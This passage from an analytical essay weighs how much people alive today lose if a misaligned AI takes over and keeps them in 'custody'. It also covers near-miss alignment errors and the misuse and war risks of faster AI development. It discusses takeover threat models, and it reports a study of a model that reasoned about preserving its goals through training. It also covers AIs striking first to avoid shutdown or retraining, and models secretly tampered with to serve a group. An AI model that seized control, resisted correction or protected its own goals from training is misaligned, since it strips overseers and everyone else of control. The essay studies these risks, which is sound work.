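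Tomasik calls the example a toy and hopes it is unrealistic, but such errors do happen. In 2019, a bug at OpenAI made a language model maximise outputs that people rated badly, which the researchers had meant to minimise. Tomasik also recalls the 2016 hacking of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A colleague meant to describe a fake security warning as "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". A meaningless reply would have done no harm, but this almost correct one gave Podesta's aide a reason to trust the hackers.

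A subtler error could give an AI a slightly wrong idea of happiness. Tomasik imagines one that creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness while trying to make them happy. For people alive today, the equivalent would be an AI that tried to improve their minds but left them anxious or depressed and kept them that way.

Tomasik therefore expects the risk of such near misses to rise and then fall as alignment research progresses, because an AI's goals would be unrelated to human values with no research and would match them with perfect research. He doesn't conclude that a nearly aligned AI would be worse overall than an indifferent one, since it might at least avoid the worst suffering, which an indifferent AI might cause in the course of its work.

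He also makes a rough calculation for someone who cares only about reducing suffering. If the future would normally contain a millionth of the suffering it could, lowering that amount would gain little, while a flipped sign could add a huge amount. A flip with a probability above one in a million would then make the goal harmful on average. This calculation doesn't apply to people alive today, who could gain centuries of good life from alignment that works.

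The loss fraction gives a more useful test for them. Suppose alignment research changes some AIs that would have taken over without tormenting anyone. Most become aligned, but a share n become near misses that are k times as bad as aligned AI is good. The research helps the average person if

n < L₀ ÷ (1 + k).

| Loss in an ordinary takeover (L₀) | Highest tolerable share of near misses if they are ten times as bad | If they are a hundred times as bad |
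|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 104 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1,010 |

People who expect generous custody should therefore worry most about near misses, since they have the least to gain from alignment and as much to lose as anyone else if it goes wrong. This could give them a reason to oppose careless alignment work, but not much reason to oppose alignment work in general, because companies already train their AIs on human preferences and would continue if independent researchers stopped. Near misses could then become more common, because fewer people would be looking for errors.

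### What this means for safety work and speed

The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that alignment research isn't reliably good for reducing s-risks. One reason is that an aligned AI might spread life, and so suffering, through space, but that would hardly affect people alive today. Its other reasons, near misses in alignment and the power that alignment could give cruel people, affect them directly.

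Some safety work is aimed at the worst outcomes in particular:

- Engineers can design an AI so that a small mistake in its goals can't turn them into their opposite. Tomasik suggests having independent teams write the goals separately and check them against each other.
- Researchers can study how AIs with different goals could bargain without threats. One proposal is to make an AI care about some harmless event as well, so that anyone trying to threaten it would threaten to cause that event and not to hurt people.
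- Developers can look for spite during training and change methods that encourage it.
- AI companies can improve their security and internal checks so that neither a thief nor a chief executive can take sole control of a powerful system.

Such work could be very valuable. Take the hopeful person again, and suppose that a takeover is 50% likely and that 1% of takeovers would be ten times as bad as aligned AI is good. Halving that 1% share would give the average person about 38 more years of expected good life. Safety work would have to lower the probability of takeover by 13 percentage points to gain as much. Nobody knows whether halving the share is easier, but most of the work on it needn't delay AI.

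The effect on the best launch date is also large. With a 50% risk of takeover, 10% yearly safety progress and the actual death rate, the best delay is zero at an L of 0.10, about five years at 0.21 and about 21 years at 1.11. These figures assume that waiting makes terrible takeovers rarer at the same rate as other takeovers. If researchers mostly turned indifferent AIs into near misses, waiting would help much less.

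The case for a short pause just before deployment depends less on these guesses. In the multiphase scenario, the best pause at the actual death rate is 1.3 years whether L is 0.10 or 0.21.

Racing probably increases the danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that competing developers have little incentive to guard against unlikely disasters, because those precautions don't make their systems better at ordinary paid work. Similarly, a reader of Bostrom's paper who gives special weight to suffering thought the poor state of the world made launching superintelligence even less appealing, though other people might see it as a reason to gamble.

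However, delay can increase the danger from human rulers. Bostrom warns that if a pause pushed AI work into the military, democratic oversight could weaken and an AI-assisted coup could become more likely. The controls needed to enforce a pause could also push a society towards totalitarianism. A government that wanted to protect people from mistreatment would therefore have to limit both its own and companies' power over AI during a pause.

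## Whether an arrangement that spares people would last

Another reply to the case for caring less about safety is that an arrangement that spares people might not last. The long lives that make advanced AI so attractive also lengthen the time a misaligned AI would have to keep sparing people. If it cured ageing, a woman aged 30 at the takeover could expect to live another 1,400 years, and she would need the AI's protection throughout.

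Estimates of how many people would survive a takeover cover only the start of that time. The 75% chance of human survival in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, for example, applies to the first 300 years, and the AI could stop sparing people during the 1,100 years after that.

### Why people in custody could enforce nothing

People today have some influence over the institutions that govern them because those institutions need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need may do more than voting to keep states serving their citizens. States depend on taxes on people's work, so they have a reason to keep people healthy and educated. They also rely on human officials, judges and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and people can revolt if everything else fails. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer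 to them less.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose this hold without a takeover, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do. States then draw their revenue from AI profits and use AI to police their citizens, which makes revolt much harder. In the milder version, people stay rich by today's standards but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

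*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. The assumption is open to doubt, since people losing their incomes might stop the process while they still could. People in custody would not have that chance, because they would have lost their power on the first day. The AI would not need their taxes or obedience, and they could not overthrow it, so their lives would depend entirely on its reasons for sparing them.

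### How durable custody would have to be

Suppose custody is as good as life under aligned AI, with ageing cured, except that each year there is an extra chance h that the arrangement ends and everyone dies. In Bostrom's model, the yearly death rate under aligned AI is 1/1,400. In custody it is h + 1/1,400, so the average person can expect to live 1/(h + 1/1,400) years, and

L = h ÷ (h + 1/1,400).

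For someone who discounts future years at 3%, the 0.03 joins the terms in the brackets.

| Extra yearly chance that custody ends in death | Chance that it lasts a century | Expected life | L if every year counts equally | L with a 3% yearly discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1,228 years | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 583 years | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 37% | 93 years | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 5% | Under 1% | 20 years | 0.99 | 0.62 |

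A risk of one in a thousand a year takes away more than half of what aligned AI could give someone who values distant years as much as near ones. The risk would have to stay below about 1 in 12,600 a year for that person to lose no more than a tenth. With the same limit on losses, someone who discounts future years at 3% could accept a risk of about 1 in 290 a year. The reply is therefore strong for people who care about living for many centuries, but not for those who mostly care about the next few decades.

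Nobody has estimated the yearly risk directly. Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction, spread evenly over his 300 years, would be just under 0.1% a year, although much of that risk comes from the takeover and the industrial expansion after it. An arrangement could also end in cruelty instead of death, which would make L higher than in the table.

An arrangement that spares people can be better than no superintelligence even if it is fragile. If the risk of collapse were 1% a year, people could expect to live 93 more years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. The two life expectancies are equal only when the risk reaches about 2.4% a year, and discounting future years doesn't change that figure.

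The best time to launch does depend on the risk in custody. Suppose a takeover is 50% likely at the start, safety improves by 10% a year, and people die at the actual rate. With a 1% yearly risk in custody, the best delay is about 19 years for someone who counts every year equally and 9 years for someone who discounts at 3%. With a 0.1% yearly risk, the best delay is about 15 years for the first person, and the second should want no delay.

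People who are unsure of the yearly risk should average the values of L, not the risks. If 1% and 0.01% seem equally likely, the average L is 0.53. Using the average risk of about 0.5% would give 0.88, which is far too pessimistic because it leaves out how many years people would gain if the arrangement proved stable.

### If the AI cares slightly about people

An AI that spares people because it cares about them slightly could stop caring as it learned more, or it could build a more capable successor that didn't care. It could also keep the same values and still stop protecting people. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that caring about "something about humans" might lead an AI to keep people well while its abilities were limited, but not once it became very intelligent. For example, an AI that enjoyed human conversation might treat people kindly until it could build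 better conversation partners. If so, a century of good treatment would be only weak evidence that the AI would keep treating people well.

Reflection could also undermine such an arrangement. Greenblatt expects it to weaken any wish to harm the particular people now alive, but it could weaken a wish to protect them in the same way. A general respect for the wishes of whoever already exists would be more likely to survive reflection.

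An AI's goals could also be very stable, because an AI with a goal has a reason to make sure its successors share it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could preserve goals far better than human institutions can. Human rulers die and their heirs reinterpret their wishes, whereas an AI can store many exact copies of its goals and use them to correct errors. They concluded that an AI-run institution strong enough to defend itself could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

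If they are right, slight care that lasted until the AI fixed its goals would probably outlive everyone now alive. But the care would have to last until then, and small differences in reliability compound. Suppose the AI replaces itself with a better version 100 times before its goals are fixed. If each replacement has a 99% chance of keeping the care, the care has a 37% chance of surviving all 100. If each has a 99.99% chance, that rises to 99%. An AI would presumably try hard to pass on its main goals, but it might try less hard with a goal that would get only a billionth of its resources.

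*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports evidence that bears on whether AI models try to preserve their goals. In ordinary test transcripts reviewed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answers and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

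Højmark and Newman think the model believed it was protecting goals that its developers wanted, but they warn that a model could protect misaligned goals in the same way. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's efforts to work out what would earn reward during training. The finding shows that a current model can think about the next round of training without being prompted. It doesn't show that the model succeeded in preserving anything, and it provides almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would keep a minor preference for centuries.

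Developers may also pass habits on without meaning to. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the behaviour developers aim for in present models will have a large influence on more powerful later ones. Developers plan over much shorter periods. OpenAI writes its guidelines for models to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. If Forethought is right, some regard for people that developers train into today's models could persist in the AI that takes over. That would make the AI more likely to care slightly about people at the start, but it would not make that care last longer.

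### If people are useful for a while

An AI that was not yet very powerful might keep people alive as allies or workers, but only while it needed them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that people keep the remaining horses mainly because they like them. He expects a capable enough AI to stop trading with people once it could turn the matter in their bodies into better trading partners.

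Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think human work could stay valuable for much longer, even after AIs are better at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone slower than yourself if your own time has a better use. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

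An AI could copy itself, so unlike the lawyer, it would not be short of time. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be short of computer chips or energy instead. If chips were scarce, it could gain by paying people to look after its machines, since people don't run on chips. If energy were scarce, it would do better to take all the power supplies and let people starve, because people need energy too and use it less efficiently. They add that a very powerful AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

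Comparative advantage is a good reason to doubt that human work would become worthless as soon as AIs surpassed people, but it gives little reason to expect people to survive for centuries. It means that people are worth hiring at some wage, but that wage could be too low to pay for their food and the land they live on. Horses could still pull carts after 1920, but for most owners the work was no longer worth the feed. An AI that already held all the power could also take what people produce and leave them only enough to keep working.

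### If people have bargains or legal rights

Salib and Goldstein mainly want to prevent a takeover. Under current law, a company can shut down or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes, which gives the AI a reason to strike first. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, since no court would be left to punish the side that broke it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a new vaccine, and a long series of those would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

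They illustrate this with a game in which an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 points and ends the game, while each completed trade is worth 3. After 1,667 trades, peace has earned more points than an attack would have. They leave out discounting, which they say would in general only raise the number of trades needed.

That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth over 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000 points today, and attacking is always better. With one trade a day, the AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace, but with one trade a year it could discount by only about 0.06%. A chance that trade will soon end has the same effect as a discount, so the bargain weakens as the AI comes to expect that it will soon have no use for people, which is when they most need the bargain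 to hold.

The bargain also depends on people being able to fight back. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to end up with 40% of the original resources if they fight, so both gain from a peaceful division that gives each more than that. An AI that had already taken over could expect to win with almost no losses, so people would have nothing to bargain with. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation breaks down "at the limit of AI power". They believe an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that limit, but an AI that had defeated every government would surely be close to it.

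Salib and Goldstein also consider an AI that uses its property and contracts to grow strong enough to attack. They suggest that people could recognise the AI's rights only as long as it did not increase its ability to harm people. This could help before a takeover, but afterwards people could no longer withdraw the rights.

Law might still protect people if several AIs shared power and relied on property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Each might then hesitate to rob people for fear of setting a precedent. But rulers have often robbed one group while protecting others. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took everything its victims owned. Many of the victims were merchants, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, yet the king and the nobility could do little to stop the seizures.

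### If the AI expects somebody to pay

An AI might keep people alive because it hopes to meet aliens who would trade resources for them. The danger is that it never meets any. Greenblatt grants that nearly all other civilisations might have better uses for their resources, but he thinks a tiny fraction willing to trade would be enough to make the hope worthwhile.

An AI that spared people at the start in the hope of payment might keep doing so, because it might get little new evidence during their lifetimes to make it stop. Its probes couldn't travel faster than light, so in 1,400 years they could get at most 1,400 light years from Earth, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across. It could learn more with telescopes, but probably not whether anyone out there would pay.

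A bigger problem is that a payer might not require the people to stay alive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save and sell records of people's brains. An AI with complete records could let the people die at any time and still have the records to sell.

In his comment on the same post, Christiano mentions a way humans could reward an AI for sparing people. A civilisation that had solved alignment could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether its own takeover was real would then have a reason to treat people well. The protection would end if the AI became confident that its takeover was real, or that the reward was too small to matter.

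### Whether the danger would fade

The main counter-reply is that sparing people would take a smaller share of the AI's resources as its economy grew. Eight billion people would need roughly the same food and space however large that economy became, so if it doubled every ten years, the share needed to keep them would fall about a thousandfold each century. The share needed to guard against any threat from them would also shrink. An AI that spared people while its economy was small would therefore have less to gain from killing them later.

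Several other dangers would probably also come early. The AI would redesign itself most heavily in its first years, and human work would presumably lose its value within decades. If the arrangement survived that period, people might be safe for a very long time.

L depends heavily on how long the extra risk lasts. Suppose the extra risk is 1% a year for the first 30 years and then disappears. For someone who counts every year equally, L is 0.26, compared with 0.93 if the risk never ends. For someone who discounts at 3%, the drop is smaller, from 0.25 to 0.17, because that person gives the early years the most weight.

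Even if sparing people gets easier over time, an AI could stop doing it if its values change or if it finds something it would rather have than living people. Competition between AIs may also end the arrangement. The war between AIs that worried Christiano most could break out long after the takeover, and an AI fighting for survival could want people's land or energy even if it were enormously rich. Without a war, AIs that spent resources on people could still gradually lose ground to AIs that did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition among companies and states to work this way.

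Soares doubts that such struggles would last, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, an AI that still cared slightly about people after its early years would face no pressure to stop. The counter-reply is therefore much stronger if the takeover is by one AI, or by several that can reliably make agreements, than if it is by rivals.

### Aligned AI could fail too

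Life under aligned AI might also end in disaster, and L measures only how much worse custody is. Let g be the yearly chance that life under aligned AI ends in everyone's death. Then

L = (h − g) ÷ (h + 1/1,400).

If h is 1% and g is 0.5%, people can expect 93 years in custody and 175 under aligned AI, so L is 0.47. If the two risks are equal, L is 0, and the durability of custody gives people no reason to prefer aligned AI.

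Gradual disempowerment is one way g could be high. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if every AI did what its developers intended, because each company and state would still have a reason to replace people with machines. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. A world of competing owners with obedient AIs could even be less safe for most people than custody under a single misaligned AI with a mild and stable liking for them.

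An AI that served people in general would be a better safeguard, because it could warn them of the danger and help them avoid it. People who still held power could also correct their mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence, for example by measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, so that governments can act before its loss becomes permanent. People in custody could take the same measurements but would have no power to act on them. This difference is the best reason to expect g to be lower than h. How much lower depends on whether people would act in time. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would, because companies that profit from replacing workers would use their wealth to influence the governments meant to restrain them.

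## Misuse and war when AI develops faster

Nearly all the replies so far depend on what a misaligned AI would do to people, so someone who puts the loss fraction, L, at zero can dismiss them. The reply about misuse and war still applies, because people can kill one another with AI that does exactly what they ask. Fast development could give people dangerous abilities before anyone has built defences, or lead rival states to fight over who gets superintelligence first.

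Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI hackers and virologists become widely available, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. They also think AI advances could upset the balance of power and make a war between great powers more likely.

These warnings don't yet show that AI should develop more slowly, because a dangerous ability may do no more harm if it arrives in 2027 than in 2028. The reply needs evidence that speed itself makes harm more likely, and there is much less evidence for that than for AI having dangerous abilities.

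### How much extra danger would cancel a year's gain

Bringing life-saving AI forward by a year saves at most the people who would have died in that year, about 62 million, or 0.76% of everyone now alive. It saves fewer if treatments take time to reach patients. So the gain disappears if developing AI faster raises the expected share of people killed by misuse or war by 0.76 percentage points.

| Share of people a disaster would kill | Rise in its probability that cancels one year's gain |
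|---|---|
| 1% (82 million) | 76 percentage points |
| 10% (820 million) | 7.6 points |
| 50% (4.1 billion) | 1.5 points |
| Everyone | 0.76 points |

Even if faster AI development were certain to cause a disaster that killed 25 million people, about 0.3% of humanity, the deaths would not cancel the gain. But most policies would change the pace of AI by weeks or months. The gain from a one-month speed-up would be cancelled if it raised the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by only about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600.

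The threshold doesn't depend on L, because people who die of a stroke or in a war the year before superintelligence arrives all miss whatever it would have brought. But the threshold should be lower if AI would add only a few years to people's lives, since most people who die of ordinary causes are old.

### What AI adds to biological and cyber attacks

Few people have the knowledge to make a biological weapon, and more could try if AI supplies some of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, several leading developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

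Evidence about what novices could do is more mixed. Some studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies, which had small samples, found little or no benefit from AI, but a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Researchers usually have to set harmless substitute tasks because a realistic test could break the law. An attacker would also need equipment and regulated materials, and would have to carry out difficult procedures. Models have improved since Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, so their evidence probably understates what current models know. It's much less clear that the practical obstacles have shrunk.

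The evidence of real misuse is better in computing. AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups use their models in attacks. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled up existing methods, and nobody knows how much of the recorded rise in attacks is due to AI and how much to better detection. Official warnings have since become more urgent. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement by intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

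Cyberattacks usually cause financial losses and disruption, and rarely kill people. To kill 62 million people, a cyberattack would have to cut off power, water or medical care across much of the world for a long time, or start a war. An engineered pandemic could kill that many directly. Biological misuse therefore matters more for this comparison, even though there is far more evidence of cyber misuse.

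### Whether defenders would use the time

Faster AI development does the most harm where defence depends on slow work that AI can't speed up much. If every new model arrived a year sooner, for attackers and defenders alike, software that finds and fixes security flaws would also arrive a year sooner. But hospitals would not replace their old equipment any faster, and there would be no extra vaccine factories.

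The best recent example is from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, and they don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

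Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that American security agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their own move. AI had overtaken a timetable that defenders thought was safe. Two of the richest technology companies can bring their plans forward by several years, but a small hospital may not be able to.

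The companies argue instead that testing finds weaknesses early enough for defenders to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is right about a slowdown that affects only careful developers. A slowdown that delayed adversaries just as much would have given everyone longer to switch.

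Speed can also help defenders. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, that Claude helped find before the attack could affect any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is already choosing new ones. If this ability had arrived a few years later, companies might have had to replace methods they had just adopted.

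In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also wrote that AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up for years, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). If months matter this much, slower progress would help defenders who used the time well.

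Attackers may also adopt new AI faster than defenders. Bengio and colleagues point out that hospitals and power companies need reliable tools, but there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security software. Attackers can work without such checks, and they can run downloadable models on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. This is the most direct evidence that faster AI development could favour attackers, but nobody has estimated how many more people would die if AI arrived a year sooner.

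### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who wants to seize a country now needs many people to cooperate. With enough capable AI, a small group could replace many of those people. The group might also tamper with a model that others rely on, so that the model secretly serves the group. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden goals, but Bengio and colleagues say nobody has established whether such tampering would work in practice, and some experts think ordinary security measures would prevent it.

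Rapid progress could help such a group by widening its lead before anyone else noticed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* doubt that one country could pull far ahead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If research ran at ten times its present speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

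A group could use AI to seize power with little violence and then dominate everyone else for centuries, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of this danger. Slower AI development might not prevent such a coup, since a pause that moved AI work into the military could make one more likely.

### How states could fight over a decisive lead

A government that expected a rival to get superintelligence first would have reason to fear weapons that could overcome even its nuclear forces. It could not rely on the rival's promise not to attack with them, so it might attack the rival's AI projects while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja think such an attack is feasible, because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. The rival might then retaliate, and the conflict could escalate into war.

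Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If every government expects rivals to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance, none has much reason to try. The proposal includes talks about which projects would provoke sabotage, agreed steps short of war, and inspections of data centres.

Critics doubt that the threats would be stable. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Another critic thinks recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that racing towards superintelligence creates the danger of mistaken attacks with or without their proposal. This is only partly reassuring, since making sabotage more acceptable could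 also make it more common. But both sides agree that the race is dangerous, which supports the case against developing AI faster.

Faster AI development leaves governments less time to find out what rivals are doing and makes any lead more valuable. A lead for one country is probably more dangerous than faster progress everywhere. If a government's crash programme brought superintelligence forward by only a month, people alive today would gain little, but rivals might be much more frightened.

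Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for preventive action. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be far more dangerous. The target's nuclear weapons might deter an attack, or make it much deadlier if it happened. If such a war would kill a tenth of humanity, developing AI a year sooner would have to raise the chance of war by 7.6 percentage points to cancel the benefit of the speed-up. Nobody has shown an effect that large, though one isn't absurd in an all-out race between nuclear powers.

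### Why waiting could also be dangerous

While people wait for superintelligence, they remain exposed to the dangers it could reduce. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. He also worries about the period just before it arrives, when weaker AI might spread such weapons, destabilise politics or provoke a major war. A long pause at that stage could leave people with powerful tools for attack before the best defences exist.

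In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) make a more general case for speed. They argue that faster technological progress means less time at each level of technology. If one level has a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 4% over 20 years and about 2% over 10. Faster growth also makes people richer, so they value extra consumption less and are willing to give up more of it for safety. The danger would then rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

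In a later version of their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks zero growth would be safe, but it doesn't show that the fastest growth is safest. They allow for exceptions when policy fails badly enough or when acceleration itself adds enough to the total risk.

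A race between states could be such an exception. A commenter in a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that even rich governments may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Greater wealth would then do little to make them cautious.

The argument also needs adjusting for people alive today, because it concerns the total risk over all time. Suppose a dangerous period would begin in 60 years and last for 40. Doubling the speed of progress would make it begin in 30 years and last for 20. Humanity would face half the danger, but many people alive today would have to live through it when they would otherwise have died before it began. This adjustment matters less for AI if, as recent cyber warnings suggest, the dangerous period has already started.

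*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether faster science causes disasters. It gives a 25% chance that experts are right about how dangerous coming technology will be, a 50% chance that slower science could still affect when the danger begins, and a 50% chance that faster science could not carry people through the danger to safety. Multiplying these gives a 6.25% chance that faster science matters for extinction risk in this way. The figures are guesses about science in general, and they leave out disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. Such disasters could easily cancel a year's gain for people alive today.

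### Yearly risk and one-off risk

Some risks, such as nuclear war, build up each year. If superintelligence would end such a risk, every year of waiting adds to the danger. Other risks arise once, at a transition. For example, rivals might fight when one of them is about to launch superintelligence, and that moment must come at some point if anyone is to launch it. Waiting reduces a one-time risk only if people use the time to make it smaller. If war would be just as likely with a launch in 2035 as with one in 2030, the risk of war is no reason to wait five years.

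Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which people should launch AI when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the yearly risk. For people alive today, that risk has to include ordinary deaths as well as disasters.

Suppose the transition would kill 10% of people on average, and a year of preparation would cut that to 9%. The expected share of people who survive it would rise from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of about 1.1%. Ordinary deaths during the year would offset 0.76 percentage points of that gain, so waiting is worthwhile only if misuse and war would kill less than about 0.35% of people in the meantime. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity means an expected loss of 0.1% of people, so waiting is better. If the yearly chance were 5%, the expected loss would be 0.5%, and launching would be better.

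Suppose the transition would kill only 3% of people on average, and each year of preparation cuts that risk by a tenth. Waiting a year would then save about 0.3% of people, fewer than die of ordinary causes in that time. Someone who thinks misaligned AI would be harmless should therefore want to hurry, even if the world is otherwise perfectly safe.

These examples assume that superintelligence would end the yearly risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI accounts for a large share of it, and tends to increase it if AI's share is small. But more capable AI could also make the other risks worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Faster development would then make each year more dangerous, and the danger may not end when superintelligence arrives. If defenders benefit more, faster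 development would make the world safer sooner.

Defence may catch up with attack sooner in computing than in biology. Installing a fix removes a software flaw from a computer, but people stay vulnerable to a new virus until somebody develops, makes and distributes a vaccine or treatment. Bengio and colleagues note that the balance between attack and defence in computing depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and safety standards, so governments and companies can influence it.

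### How a pause can backfire

Even if slower development would be safer in principle, trying to slow it could increase the danger of misuse and war. Several of the ways Bostrom lists that a pause could go wrong would have this effect. If AI work moved into the military, it might emphasize destructive uses more. If only one country paused, the work could shift to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. Even campaigning for a pause might draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition.

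An international agreement could itself lead to conflict if some governments cheated or accused others of cheating. Bostrom also fears that a pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

Other items on his list are political. Badly designed rules could produce paperwork without reducing risk. If no disaster followed a warning, people might ignore later warnings. Some campaigners could become violent. AI companies could unite against safety researchers and reduce their influence.

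Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, and some of them could arise without a pause. For example, a government racing for a decisive lead also has reason to move AI work into secret military projects. The dangers he describes are a good argument against a careless ban but a weaker one for acceleration, because governments could avoid most of them by declining to subsidise faster development, without banning anything.

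A worldwide ban on AI development that covered military projects would avoid some of the dangers of a national one, but it would be more likely to become permanent. Bostrom suggests a more limited arrangement for a close race between the United States and China, in which both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

### Defences and agreements between states

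Alignment research alone would not remove these dangers, since an AI that reliably followed the orders of a terrorist or an ambitious general would make them worse. Someone who thinks misaligned AI would be harmless still has good reason to support secure software, faster vaccine production and limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the expected share of people killed by misuse or war would save 8.2 million lives, as many as bringing life-saving AI forward by about 48 days.

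Most of this work doesn't require slower AI, and some of it would make faster AI safer. McAleese recommends "differential technological development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Some of the work also overlaps with alignment research. For example, developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, although people may be able to remove that training from a model they can download.

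Agreements between states can reduce the danger of war in ways that improving a model cannot. Inspections would let governments see whether a rival was close to a decisive lead, which would make them less likely to attack over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could bring governments to accept such inspections. But their approach could conflict with preventing misuse. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, but keeping powerful models away from thieves requires strong protection. An agreement would therefore have to let developers guard their models against theft without making rivals fear that they could no longer stop a bid for dominance.
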